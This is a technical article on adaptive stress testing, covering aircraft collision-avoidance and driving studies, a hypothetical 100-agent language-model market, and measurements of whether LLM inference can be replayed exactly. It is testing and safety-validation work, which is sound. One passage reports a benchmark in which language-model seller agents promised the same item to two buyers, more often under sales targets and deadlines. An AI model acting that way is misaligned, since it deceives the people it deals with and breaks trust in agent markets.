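# Adaptive stress testing for populations of language-model agents

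## Adaptive stress testing and language-model agent populations

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding out how a system is likely to fail. It simulates the system under random influences, such as wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other people. A search procedure chooses those influences over repeated runs, looking for the most probable sequence that ends in failure. Researchers at NASA, Stanford University and other institutions introduced AST in 2015 to test ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision, and by 2018 some of them had applied it to automated driving. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still lists the search for the most likely failure among the three main aims of safety validation.

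Groups of language-model agents pose a similar testing problem. The agents trade, pass work to one another and edit the same files, and the group can fail even when each agent has passed its own tests. AST looks well suited to finding such failures in advance because it treats the system as a black box, so the tester doesn't need to know how the system works inside. AST does, however, need a simulator that behaves in particular ways.

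### Why look for the most likely failure

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals for testing in a simulator. In falsification, the tester looks for any sequence of random influences that makes the system break a safety requirement. In most-likely failure analysis, which includes AST, the tester looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability. In failure probability estimation, the tester estimates how often the system fails overall.

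Finding just any failure is often too easy. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. No driving system could avoid that crash, and a search that is free to move the other car can always produce it. The failure is real, but engineers learn almost nothing from it. Penalising improbable behaviour steers the search towards crashes that could happen in ordinary traffic.

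Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add two reasons for finding the most likely failure. It shows engineers a way of failing that they can then fix, and its probability is an upper bound on that of any other failing sequence. But the bound applies to each sequence individually, so a system with a million improbable ways to fail may still fail often. The bound also holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues concede that the search can settle on a local one. They also concede that AST needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. If the model of pilots understates how often they turn sharply, the failure AST reports as most likely may not be the most likely one with real pilots.

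### The objective and the reward

The simulator consists of the system under test, such as collision avoidance software, whose failures the tester is looking for, and the environment, which is everything around that system. At each time step $t$ the system observes the environment and acts. The environment then changes in response to that action and to a disturbance $x_t$, a random input that the search can choose. In the aircraft work the disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, except for the climbs and descents that the software had ordered. The simulator state $s_t$ combines the internal states of the system and the environment. A disturbance model, written $p(x_t \mid s_t)$, gives the probability of each disturbance in state $s_t$ during normal operation. Testers fit this model to data or ask experts to provide it.

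A failure event $E$ is the set of simulator states that count as failure. For aircraft, Lee and colleagues used the standard near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Runs that never enter $E$ are still informative because some come much closer to failure than others. The miss distance $d$ measures how close a run comes to failure. For aircraft, it is the distance between them at their closest point.

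With $T$ as the last time step, AST seeks

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E .$$

Lee and colleagues assume that the disturbances are independent over time, given the state, so the product is the probability of the whole sequence. Where a disturbance is continuous, such as a turn rate, $p$ is a density. The product can then be used to rank sequences, but it is not a probability.

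AST hands this problem to reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that learn by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The learner plays the adversary. It picks a disturbance at each step, and its reward is

$$R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run has ended without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every step before the end.} \end{cases}$$

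Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, zero or larger. Adding the rewards over a run gives the return:

$$G = B + \log p(x_0 \mid s_0) + \log p(x_1 \mid s_1) + \dots + \log p(x_{T-1} \mid s_{T-1}),$$

where the terminal term $B$ is $R_E$ if the run ended in failure and $-d$ if it did not. A reinforcement learner adds rewards up, while the probability of a sequence is a product, and the logarithm reconciles the two: the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product. Among runs that fail, $R_E$ is the same for all, so the run with the highest return is also the most probable.

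Between a run that fails and a run that does not, the size of the bonus matters. A failing run $f$ outscores a harmless run $h$ only if

$$R_E + d_h \; > \; \log p(h) - \log p(f),$$

where $p(h)$ and $p(f)$ stand for the probabilities of the two whole sequences. If the bonus is too small, the learner will prefer a probable near miss to an improbable failure. Lee and colleagues state the requirement in words, but the last line of their derivation hides it. There they replace the sum of logarithms with the plain product of probabilities and leave the bonus and the miss distance as they were, and the result is not equivalent to $G$. A product of probabilities never exceeds 1, so in that version likelihood could hardly ever outweigh the bonus. In the true return it easily can.

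Koren and colleagues instead give a failure a reward of zero and penalize any run that ends without a failure. The penalty is a large constant plus a multiple of the miss distance. For a cart that has to balance a pole, they set the constant to 10,000 and the multiplier to 1,000.

Neither version grades failures by severity, so a narrow failure counts the same as a terrible one. Once the learner has found a failure, it works only on making that failure more probable. The miss distance is optional, and a tester without one can substitute a large constant. But then every harmless run gets the same penalty, and the learner has no indication of which runs came closer to failure. This is why Lee and colleagues say that a good miss distance can greatly speed up the search.

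### Searching through seeds

In the simplest case, the learner has access to the whole simulator state and sets the disturbances directly. The aircraft researchers could not do this because the US Federal Aviation Administration had given them the collision avoidance software as a compiled program that kept hidden internal state between calls. They worked around this with what they call a seed-action simulator.

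Computer simulations get their randomness from a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting integer, the seed, into a stream of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same stream, so the learner can choose a seed instead of a disturbance, and the simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from $p(x \mid s)$. The learner needs only three operations. The first resets the simulator to a fixed starting state. The second takes a seed, advances the simulation one step, and returns the probability of the disturbance drawn, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The third reports whether the run is over. As Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* points out, this arrangement may suit organisations that do not want to reveal anything about how their system works.

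Numerically close seeds, such as 4,182 and 4,183, produce unrelated disturbances, so the learner cannot use one seed's score to predict how its neighbours will score. It can only try sequences of seeds and explore further from those that have produced promising results. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) suits this problem because it builds a tree of choices and runs more simulations, called rollouts, on the branches that have scored well.

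In Lee and colleagues' version for seed-action simulators, each node of the tree is a sequence of seeds used so far, and the root is the empty sequence. Each node stores its visit count and the seeds the search has tried there, along with a visit count and an average return $Q$ for each of those seeds. One iteration goes as follows.

1. The algorithm resets the simulator to the starting state and begins at the root.
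2. At a node already in the tree, it decides whether to try something new. If the number of seeds tried there is less than $kN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the node and $k$ and $\alpha$ are settings, it draws a new seed at random. This rule is progressive widening. Without it the algorithm would draw a fresh seed on every visit, since there are vastly many, and would never return to any branch often enough to learn its worth.
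3. It selects the seed with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\log N / n}$, where $n$ counts the visits to that seed and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours seeds that have done well, the second those with few trials. A seed drawn a moment ago has $n = 0$ and an infinite bonus, so the algorithm always tries it at once.
4. It steps the simulator with the selected seed, records the reward and moves to the child node, repeating steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a sequence of seeds that the tree does not yet contain.
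5. It adds that sequence to the tree as a new node. This is expansion.
6. From there it performs a rollout, drawing seeds uniformly at random until the run ends. Uniform seeds produce disturbances in their normal proportions, so the rollout is an ordinary simulation from that point on.
7. It passes the rewards back up the path. For each seed used inside the tree it raises $n$ by one and moves $Q$ towards the return $q$ collected from that point onwards, by $(q - Q)/n$, which keeps $Q$ equal to the average.

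The algorithm also records the best complete run it has seen, because the tree alone would not preserve it. The best run usually comes from a rollout, and seeds drawn in rollouts never enter the tree. When the budget runs out, the algorithm returns that run's list of seeds.

With the settings from the aircraft experiments ($k = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.85$ and 2,000 iterations), the widening rule leaves the root with about 320 different seeds, each tried six times on average. If every visit used a new seed, the root would have 2,000 seeds, each tried once.

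The algorithm never saves or inspects the simulator's hidden state. To return to a node ten steps into a run, it resets the simulator and feeds in the same ten seeds, which take the simulator through the same ten states. The method depends on this repeatability. If the same seeds led to different states, the averages at a node would mix unrelated situations, and the final list of seeds would no longer reproduce the failure it came from. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that every random process in the simulator draws on the generator that the seed controls. Programs that call a language model often break this assumption.

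Differential adaptive stress testing compares two systems by running two copies of the simulator on the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline such as its predecessor. The learner receives the bonus when the tested system fails and an equal penalty when the baseline fails, which steers the search toward weaknesses that a new version has introduced.

### Language-model agents and how they affect one another

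A large language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the available tools, and observes the outcome. The surrounding software turns the model's text into actions, such as a database query or a payment, and turns the results into text for the next round. It may also give the agent a memory that lasts beyond a single exchange.

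Agents form a population when what one of them does can change what another knows or does. They can influence each other by exchanging messages, but also indirectly through a shared file or calendar. In a market, they can do so through prices and stock, since a purchase by one agent removes an option for the rest. Memory can make this influence last, because an agent that has recorded a bad experience with a supplier may avoid that supplier long after the cause has gone. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 seldom connected agents on purpose, although coding tools already start several worker agents in parallel, and assistants serving different employees can work on the same documents.

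Testing each agent for safety does not establish how a population of them will behave. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Institutional AI* (2026) and *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argue much the same, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises those who deploy agents to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. The mechanisms are more persuasive than this agreement, which is not evidence. A test of a single agent covers the inputs that the tester thought of, whereas in a population the inputs are whatever the other agents produce. Errors can spread from one agent to the next. Agents also tend to adopt one another's mistakes,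 so agreement among five of them may be no stronger evidence than one agent's answer. Agents built on similar models also share weaknesses, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead them all at once, a risk that the 2025 report calls monoculture collapse.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents listed goods, haggled, arranged deliveries and rated one another for 30 simulated days. The researchers then copied the saved market many times and let different models control 20 of the agents for a further week. The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so a seller could promise the same tablet to two buyers, and each negotiation might look reasonable to anyone who read it alone. All five models tested made such double promises under ordinary instructions, in 71 attempts altogether. When the researchers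 added sales targets and deadlines, without asking any agent to break a rule, the figure rose to 107.

This is only partly a failure of the population, because the seller could have consulted its own records and an auditor could name the agent at fault. Testing agents one at a time is less likely to catch a failure to which each agent contributes a little without doing anything wrong.

### A market of 100 agents

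Suppose a market has 100 agents, all running on the same language model, and each can buy and sell. A run lasts 20 rounds. In every round, each agent reads its messages and the open offers, calls the model once, and places an order, fills another agent's, or waits. That makes 2,000 model calls per run. The market fails if most orders go unfilled over the last five rounds.

For example, the payment service might go down for a round, leaving some sellers unpaid. Those sellers hold back stock until the payments clear. Buyers whose orders went unfilled note in memory that sellers have become unreliable, and offer less. Sellers see the lower offers and hold back longer. Each of these decisions is defensible, and because one model makes all of them, they tend to go the same way.

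In AST terms, the system under test is the agents, their instructions, their memories and the rules of the market. The environment includes the payment service, the message network and outside demand. Candidate disturbances include the faults that Reid and colleagues recommend injecting, such as delayed responses, malformed messages, contradictory tool results and agents that drop out. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulator of agent markets, also offers tests of how a market evolves under unexpected shocks. A tester could also let the search control the random draws by which a language model picks its words, or try to hold them fixed.

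To keep the arithmetic simple, the only disturbance in this example is a payment service outage, which has a 2% probability in each round. The failure event can be detected by counting filled and unfilled orders, without judging what anyone meant. The miss distance can be the percentage of orders filled in the last five rounds, minus 50. With a failure bonus of 100, five invented runs would score as follows.

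| Outages in the run | Log-probability of the outages | Orders filled, last five rounds | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | 95% | −45.4 |
| One, early | −4.3 | 70% | −24.3 |
| One, in round 14 | −4.3 | 51% | −5.3 |
| Two, in rounds 14 and 15 | −8.2 | 40% (failure) | 91.8 |
| Three, in rounds 13 to 15 | −12.1 | 30% (failure) | 87.9 |

The returns rise as the market gets closer to freezing, which lets a search make progress before it finds its first failure. Three outages do more damage than two but are less probable, so the run with two has the higher return. Without the bonus, the near miss in the third row would have had a higher return than both failures.

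The units of the miss distance also matter. If the tester had written it as a fraction, 0.45 instead of 45, the run with no outages would have scored about −0.9 and the run with one early outage about −4.5, so the search would have learned not to cause outages.

The two-outage run has a probability of about 1 in 3,600. Suppose no other pair of outages freezes the market, but any three outages do. There are 1,140 ways to place three outages in 20 rounds. Each has a probability of about 1 in 176,000, but their combined probability is about 1 in 155, roughly 23 times that of the two-outage run. AST would still return the run with two outages, in rounds 14 and 15.

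## What the aircraft and traffic simulations relied on

The invented market leaves out the hard practical step of building a simulator that the search can use. Lee and colleagues had to build one for ACAS X. They tested prototypes during the software's development, and how they set up the simulator explains much of why the method worked.

### The ACAS X experiments

ACAS X issues advisories roughly 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The tested version issued advisories only about vertical speed, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend." Every simulated aircraft carried the same prototype, and each run lasted at most 50 one-second steps.

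Very little in these runs was random. At each step, a statistical model supplied each pilot's intended acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate, for up to six random numbers with two aircraft and nine with three. The simulator also drew the starting positions at random, once per encounter, before the search began. The sensors had no noise, and the aircraft moved by fixed equations. Pilots always obeyed advisories, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three.

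The model of the pilots came from recorded traffic. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers built such models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The researchers picked out the encounters between aircraft and fitted two Bayesian networks to them, which are graphs of how variables depend on one another. One network generates the starting state, and the other generates the changes from one time step to the next.

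Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations of the tree search on each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. Several of these happened because of the pilot's delay. ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb while the aircraft was above the other one, but the two crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the climb began from below and brought them together. The search chose the pilots' behaviour, so the 18% is the share of starting positions from which it reached a failure, not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails.

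The tree search was also compared with plain Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the simulator on random seeds without learning from the results. Both got the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near collisions as the time limit grew, while Monte Carlo found none at any limit tested. Guiding the search clearly helped, although plain sampling is the weakest possible baseline.

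Lee and colleagues used differential AST to look for encounters that ended in a near collision under ACAS X but not under its predecessor, TCAS. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. Of those 27,000 runs, 28 contained such a failure, from 10 starting positions. When they searched for near collisions under TCAS but not ACAS X, they found 39, from 22 starting positions. The search also showed that ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which spares pilots unnecessary warnings but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

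### Three aircraft that agree in pairs

For encounters between three aircraft, Lee and colleagues artificially placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all flying towards the centre and due to meet after about 40 seconds. They ran 1,000 iterations on each of 100 encounters and found a near collision in 25. This rate is higher than the one for two aircraft, but it does not show that a third aircraft adds danger, because the starting positions came from a different source.

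One kind of failure in this set requires at least three aircraft. The software on each pair of aircraft exchanges messages to settle which one climbs and which descends, so that the pilots don't manoeuvre in the same direction. With three aircraft, these agreements can contradict one another. Suppose A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each agreement makes sense by itself, but together they give every aircraft one instruction to climb and another to descend.

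By rule, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the others climb or descend around it. This works as long as only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, but in the encounters the search found, all three did. They received the same advisory, held the same vertical rate and kept closing on one another. In the published example, the near collision came after 38 seconds.

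The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, but the search found it without any information about the coordination rules. Every component worked as its designers intended, and the failure came from how the components interacted. This is the best evidence from the aircraft work that AST can find failures of interaction, though an encounter between three aircraft is much smaller than a market of 100 agents.

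### A car and two pedestrians

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each step, the search set six numbers for each pedestrian: the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, each in two directions. With two pedestrians, it set 12 numbers per step, in runs of up to 100 steps.

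The researchers compared tree search over seeds with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances directly from the relative positions and velocities of the car and the pedestrians. For two pedestrians, they put the tree search at 1.61 billion simulator steps and the neural network at one million. The tree search total includes 100 repetitions, so a single search took about 16 million steps on average. The neural network also found a more probable collision than the tree search did.

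Part of the reason is that one seed fixed all 12 numbers. A seed that moved one pedestrian usefully also moved the other arbitrarily, and the tree search could not keep the useful movement without the arbitrary one.

Finding a failure also took far more simulation steps when it required unusual behaviour. With a single pedestrian, the tree search needed 491 million steps from one starting point and 1.85 million from another two metres further back, where a pedestrian who kept walking would collide with the car.

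The car was to blame only in the second of the three scenarios. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, which its designers could fix by making it look beyond the kerb. In the other two, including the one with two pedestrians, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian. They had set the search to look for any collision, and they learned nothing about the car from some of those it found.

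### Six conditions

The aircraft and traffic studies suggest that AST needs six conditions. Some studies met them better than others, and the shortfalls show why each condition is needed.

1. The simulator can replay a run exactly from its seeds. Tree search needs this every time it returns to a node, and the likelihoods need it as well. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, write the probability of a step as $p(x \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s, x)$: the probability of the disturbance, times the probability of the next state $s'$ once the disturbance is known. AST counts only the first factor. That is correct if the simulator has no other source of randomness. Otherwise AST rates a run as more probable than it is. Robotics does not always meet this condition, since Gazebo, a robot simulator, is non-deterministic,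 as *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) notes. A neural network that learns from many runs can tolerate some stray randomness because it does not have to revisit earlier states. Engineers who want to study the failure afterwards still need the replay.

2. There are few disturbances, and the tester knows how probable each one is. The number matters when the search picks a disturbance, because the options multiply with every actor. Corso and colleagues tested a car turning left among four others, each with seven possible disturbances, such as braking hard or switching on a turn signal. That gives 2,401 combinations per step. They let only one driver deviate at a time, which cut the number to 28 but also ruled out any failure that needs two drivers to do something odd at once.

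The probabilities affect the reward at every step, but only the aircraft work took them from extensive data. At the pedestrian crossing, Koren and colleagues assumed a normal distribution in which pedestrians on average keep walking straight. Corso and colleagues had no driving data and picked round numbers, such as 1 in 1,000 per step for a sudden change of speed. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, controlled eight vehicles with five actions each, which gives 390,625 combinations. They argue that it may be infeasible to write down a distribution when actions are discrete and the actors depend on one another. Instead of using likelihood, they trained a classifier on human judgements of which states look dangerous. Such a search can find failures but doesn't show which ones are likely. When Corso and colleagues sampled all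 disturbances equally often, they found failures in 3.3% of runs, up from 0.11% with their assumed probabilities, but those failures were far less probable.

3. Rollouts are cheap. Each iteration of the tree search is a complete run from the starting state, so the two-aircraft experiment took 200,000 runs and up to ten million steps. This was affordable because ACAS X chooses its advisories by looking them up in a table. If each step had needed one second of computing, the experiment would have kept a single processor busy for 116 days. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, in which two simulated ships try to make a third one fail, shows how the cost grows with a more detailed simulator. Training the search for ten million decisions took 5.4 days on average on 64 processor cores, even with the fastest of three learning algorithms. A tester who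 can't afford many rollouts loses the advantage of the tree. After 50 iterations with the aircraft settings, the root would have about 14 seeds with three or four trials each, too few to tell a good seed from a lucky one.

4. A program can compute whether a run has failed and, if not, how close it came. The search uses both answers when it assigns the final reward. In the aircraft work they were a matter of geometry. The distance was only a rough guide, though. Two aircraft 150 feet apart, one directly above the other, do not count as a near collision, while two aircraft 450 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet vertically do, despite the greater distance between them. A rough guide is enough to get a search started. An error in the failure event does more harm, because the search will then optimise for the wrong thing, as it did at the pedestrian crossing. Koren and colleagues proposed counting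 only collisions for which the car was responsible, but that requires a formal definition of blame.

5. There is a clear line between the system under test and its environment. The search relies on this line when it chooses a disturbance, since it may change only what lies outside the system. In the aircraft simulator the line ran through the pilot. Before responding to an advisory, the pilot belonged to the environment. Afterwards the pilot's vertical movements followed a fixed rule. The search exploited the gap: in some of the near collisions it flew the aircraft hard in the wrong direction during the seconds between the advisory and the response. Lee and colleagues dismissed these cases as very rare in practice. Had the search controlled the pilots throughout, it could have caused crashes simply by having them ignore the software. With the line drawn too far the other way, a tester misses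 failures that start with an actor whom the simulator treats as perfectly reliable.

6. The system behaves in the simulator as it does in use. No step of the algorithm checks this. It matters at the end, when engineers take the returned run as information about the real system. Lee and colleagues had an advantage here because they ran the actual prototype software, and ACAS X processes a sensor reading in the same way whether it comes from a simulator or an aircraft. The ship study shows how specific a result can be to the system tested. Its search caused a collision in 68% of traffic situations when the ship under test avoided others by turning to starboard. When the researchers changed the turn to port, the same trained search succeeded in only 19%.

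Even with the right software, a test needs surroundings realistic enough to draw out the software's real behaviour. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that a simulation can have a more accurate sensor model but still include other road users who respond unrealistically, which may change the test's conclusion. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed air traffic control instead of a conflicting TCAS advisory. The simulator that Lee and colleagues used could not have produced that sequence, because its pilots always obeyed advisories. According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS X team also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and used the data to correct and validate their simulation tools. Nine months of ordinary flights later revealed further changes the software needed.

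### Limits that remain

An unsuccessful search is not evidence of safety, even when all six conditions are met. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search returned a run without a near collision. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible from those starting positions or the search had missed one. In theory, the tree search reaches the best answer as the number of iterations grows without limit, but 2,000 iterations do not guarantee it.

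The ship study shows that an unsuccessful search does not by itself establish that a situation is safe. Its researchers tried three learning algorithms on the same 100 traffic situations. In one situation, the ship under test was much faster than its two adversaries. Two of the algorithms found no collision, but the third found one by setting a wider course and then turning sharply. In two other situations, none of the algorithms found a collision, and the researchers concluded that the adversaries could not have reached the ship at all. Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible under stated assumptions, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is difficult to scale to large systems.

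*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reports that in practice AST tends to find unavoidable failures and to find the same types of failure repeatedly. Lee and colleagues got variety by starting from 100 different encounters and then sorting the failures by hand.

The likelihood AST assigns to a failure is only as accurate as the disturbance model. Small errors compound because AST multiplies the probabilities of all the steps. If the model overstates each step's probability by 10%, the estimated likelihood of a 50-step run is about 117 times too high.

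Lee and colleagues' simulator overestimated how often one aircraft suddenly climbs or dives towards another, though it already treated this as rare. Real pilots get an early warning of nearby traffic before any advisory, which makes such manoeuvres less common, but the simulator left that warning out. The researchers could correct for this because they knew how pilots behave. Redesigning ACAS X to intervene earlier would have reduced the risk but produced more alerts, so the decision depended on how rare the manoeuvre really was.

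## Measurements of whether language-model runs can be replayed

The tree search in the aircraft work returned to an earlier situation by resetting the simulator and feeding in the same seeds. In a market of language-model agents, the same seeds would also have to reproduce every word the agents wrote, because each message becomes part of another agent's input. Since 2025, several groups have measured how reliably a language model reproduces its output, and engineers have built serving software that makes the output exactly repeatable. Replay works well for testers who run models on their own hardware but poorly for those who rent the models.

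### Why temperature zero and a fixed seed are not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the sampler always takes the most probable token. Above zero it draws at random, but a seed can make the draws repeatable. The same prompt should therefore give the same text at temperature zero, or at a higher temperature with a fixed seed.

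Replaying a run often produces different output because the model's token probabilities shift. Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme case: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch because graphics processors work far more efficiently that way. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding changes with the load on the server. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this change can be enough to reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token.

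Thinking Machines Lab found that the same calculation on the same batch gives identical results every time. It therefore rejected what had been a common explanation for varying outputs, that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. The outputs vary because the server batches a request with different other requests each time, which the user neither sees nor controls. Such a server lacks batch invariance, meaning that its output for one request depends on which others share the batch.

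To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved kernel.

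Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, had a model answer 350 requests one at a time and then again in varying batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference almost no tokens matched position by position. So a replay can look reliable on short answers and fail badly on long ones.

A model's wording can change without changing its decision. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, again at temperature zero. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Changes in wording matter more in a market than on a maths test, because other agents read the text as well as the decision.

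Runs sampled at temperatures above zero can also fail to replay. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the token probabilities of four models under different batch sizes. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed appreciably, while those close to 0 or 1 changed much less. A fixed seed supplies the same random number, but that number can pick a different token if the probabilities have changed. An agent choosing between two similarly likely actions is therefore more likely to act differently on replay than one with an obvious next move.

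### What exact replay costs on one's own hardware

SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, soon added a deterministic mode that uses the new kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 62% for the Thinking Machines version. In its hardest test, 50 trials produced up to 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. SGLang also accepts a separate seed for each request, which in principle makes runs repeatable at any temperature.

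Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded sampling reproduced the same output as long as every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling. When one neighbouring request used another sampling setting, the output changed in all 20 tests. A market whose agents have different sampling settings could therefore fail to replay even with the deterministic mode switched on.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and then rechecks it in blocks of fixed size, where the order of additions is always the same. If a token fails the check, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests passed without any correction. The main advantage is that only requests that need exact replay incur the extra work. In SGLang at the time, making one request out of eleven deterministic cut the output of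 the whole batch from 931 to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 kept it at 911. This advantage matters little for a replayable market, because all 2,000 of its calls have to repeat. When Xin and colleagues made every request deterministic, the median request took about four to five times as long with a reimplementation of LLM-42 as with their own system, Detent.

Detent starts from the observation that many fast kernels are individually batch-invariant, but outputs can vary because the serving software switches between kernels according to the batch. Xin and colleagues identify the few quantities through which the batch affects that choice and fix them before serving begins. Each token then takes 4% to 17% longer than on standard software, compared with 67% to more than 900% longer for the built-in deterministic modes they tested. They also sampled 512 answers at temperature 1 from each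 of three models. Each answer stayed bit-for-bit identical when the batch changed, and throughput was 8% to 16% below standard.

Other recent papers report overheads in the same range. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape constant and adds 5% to 7% to the running time, whereas batch-invariant kernels more than doubled it. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, and reports negligible overhead when they are used to generate text.

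These systems guarantee a replay only while the rest of the setup stays the same. Detent's outputs match within a given model, set of hardware and group of fixed settings, and each new version of the serving software requires working out the settings again. Settings tuned for one kind of traffic can also be up to four times slower on another. These limits are not a serious obstacle to a testing campaign that lasts a few weeks, but they make a list of seeds a poor way to archive a failure.

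### Hosted models

Customers who buy access to a model can't install other kernels, because the seller runs the servers. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes a seed that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic" and a fingerprint that shows when the configuration has changed. Microsoft, which sells the same models, warns that outputs can still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

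Some providers have removed the temperature setting too. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same for Claude Sonnet 5. Testers therefore can't make these models choose the most probable token at every step or fix the random draws. To replay a population built on these models exactly, they have to use recordings.

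### From one model call to a market

Runs of a population also differ for reasons that are unrelated to arithmetic and that a fixed seed does not control. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the sources of variation in agents by where they enter, and most of them lie outside the model. In the market, two offers may reach a buyer in either order, which changes the buyer's prompt. Two agents may order the last tablet within milliseconds of each other, so that network delay decides who gets it. A live website may have changed since the last run. An agent's memory may still hold notes from the previous run if the reset missed a file, and the provider may have updated the model between runs.

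The tester can deal with most of them by running the simulator on its own clock, delivering messages in an order that depends only on simulated time, and answering tool calls from fixed data. Each of these makes the simulated market a little less like the real one, where a race for the last tablet may cause the failure. It is better to treat the order of arrival as a disturbance, so that the search can choose who wins the race and the simulator can repeat it.

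Without such precautions, runs of even a single agent vary widely. In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent 50 times on each of two programming tasks at temperature zero. The standard deviation of the number of tokens it wrote was 43% of the mean on the first task and 103% on the second. In 31 of the 50 attempts at the second task, the agent got stuck in a loop of useless tool calls and text. The tools ran live, so batch effects may not explain all of this variation.

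Agents that share a server can also affect each other through batching. If an outage makes one seller write a longer message, the batches change for every agent on that server, and a buyer who never dealt with the seller may get a different answer from the model. The search would then record a rounding difference as an effect of the outage. On a private server, the tester could in theory recreate the batches by sending the same requests in the same order, but the first difference between two runs would change all the later batches. Batch invariance prevents agents from affecting each other this way, which may matter more to a population test than replay does.

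Small error rates per call become large ones per run. Suppose each call in the market replays exactly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. A run of 2,000 calls then replays with probability

$$0.999^{2000} \approx 0.135 .$$

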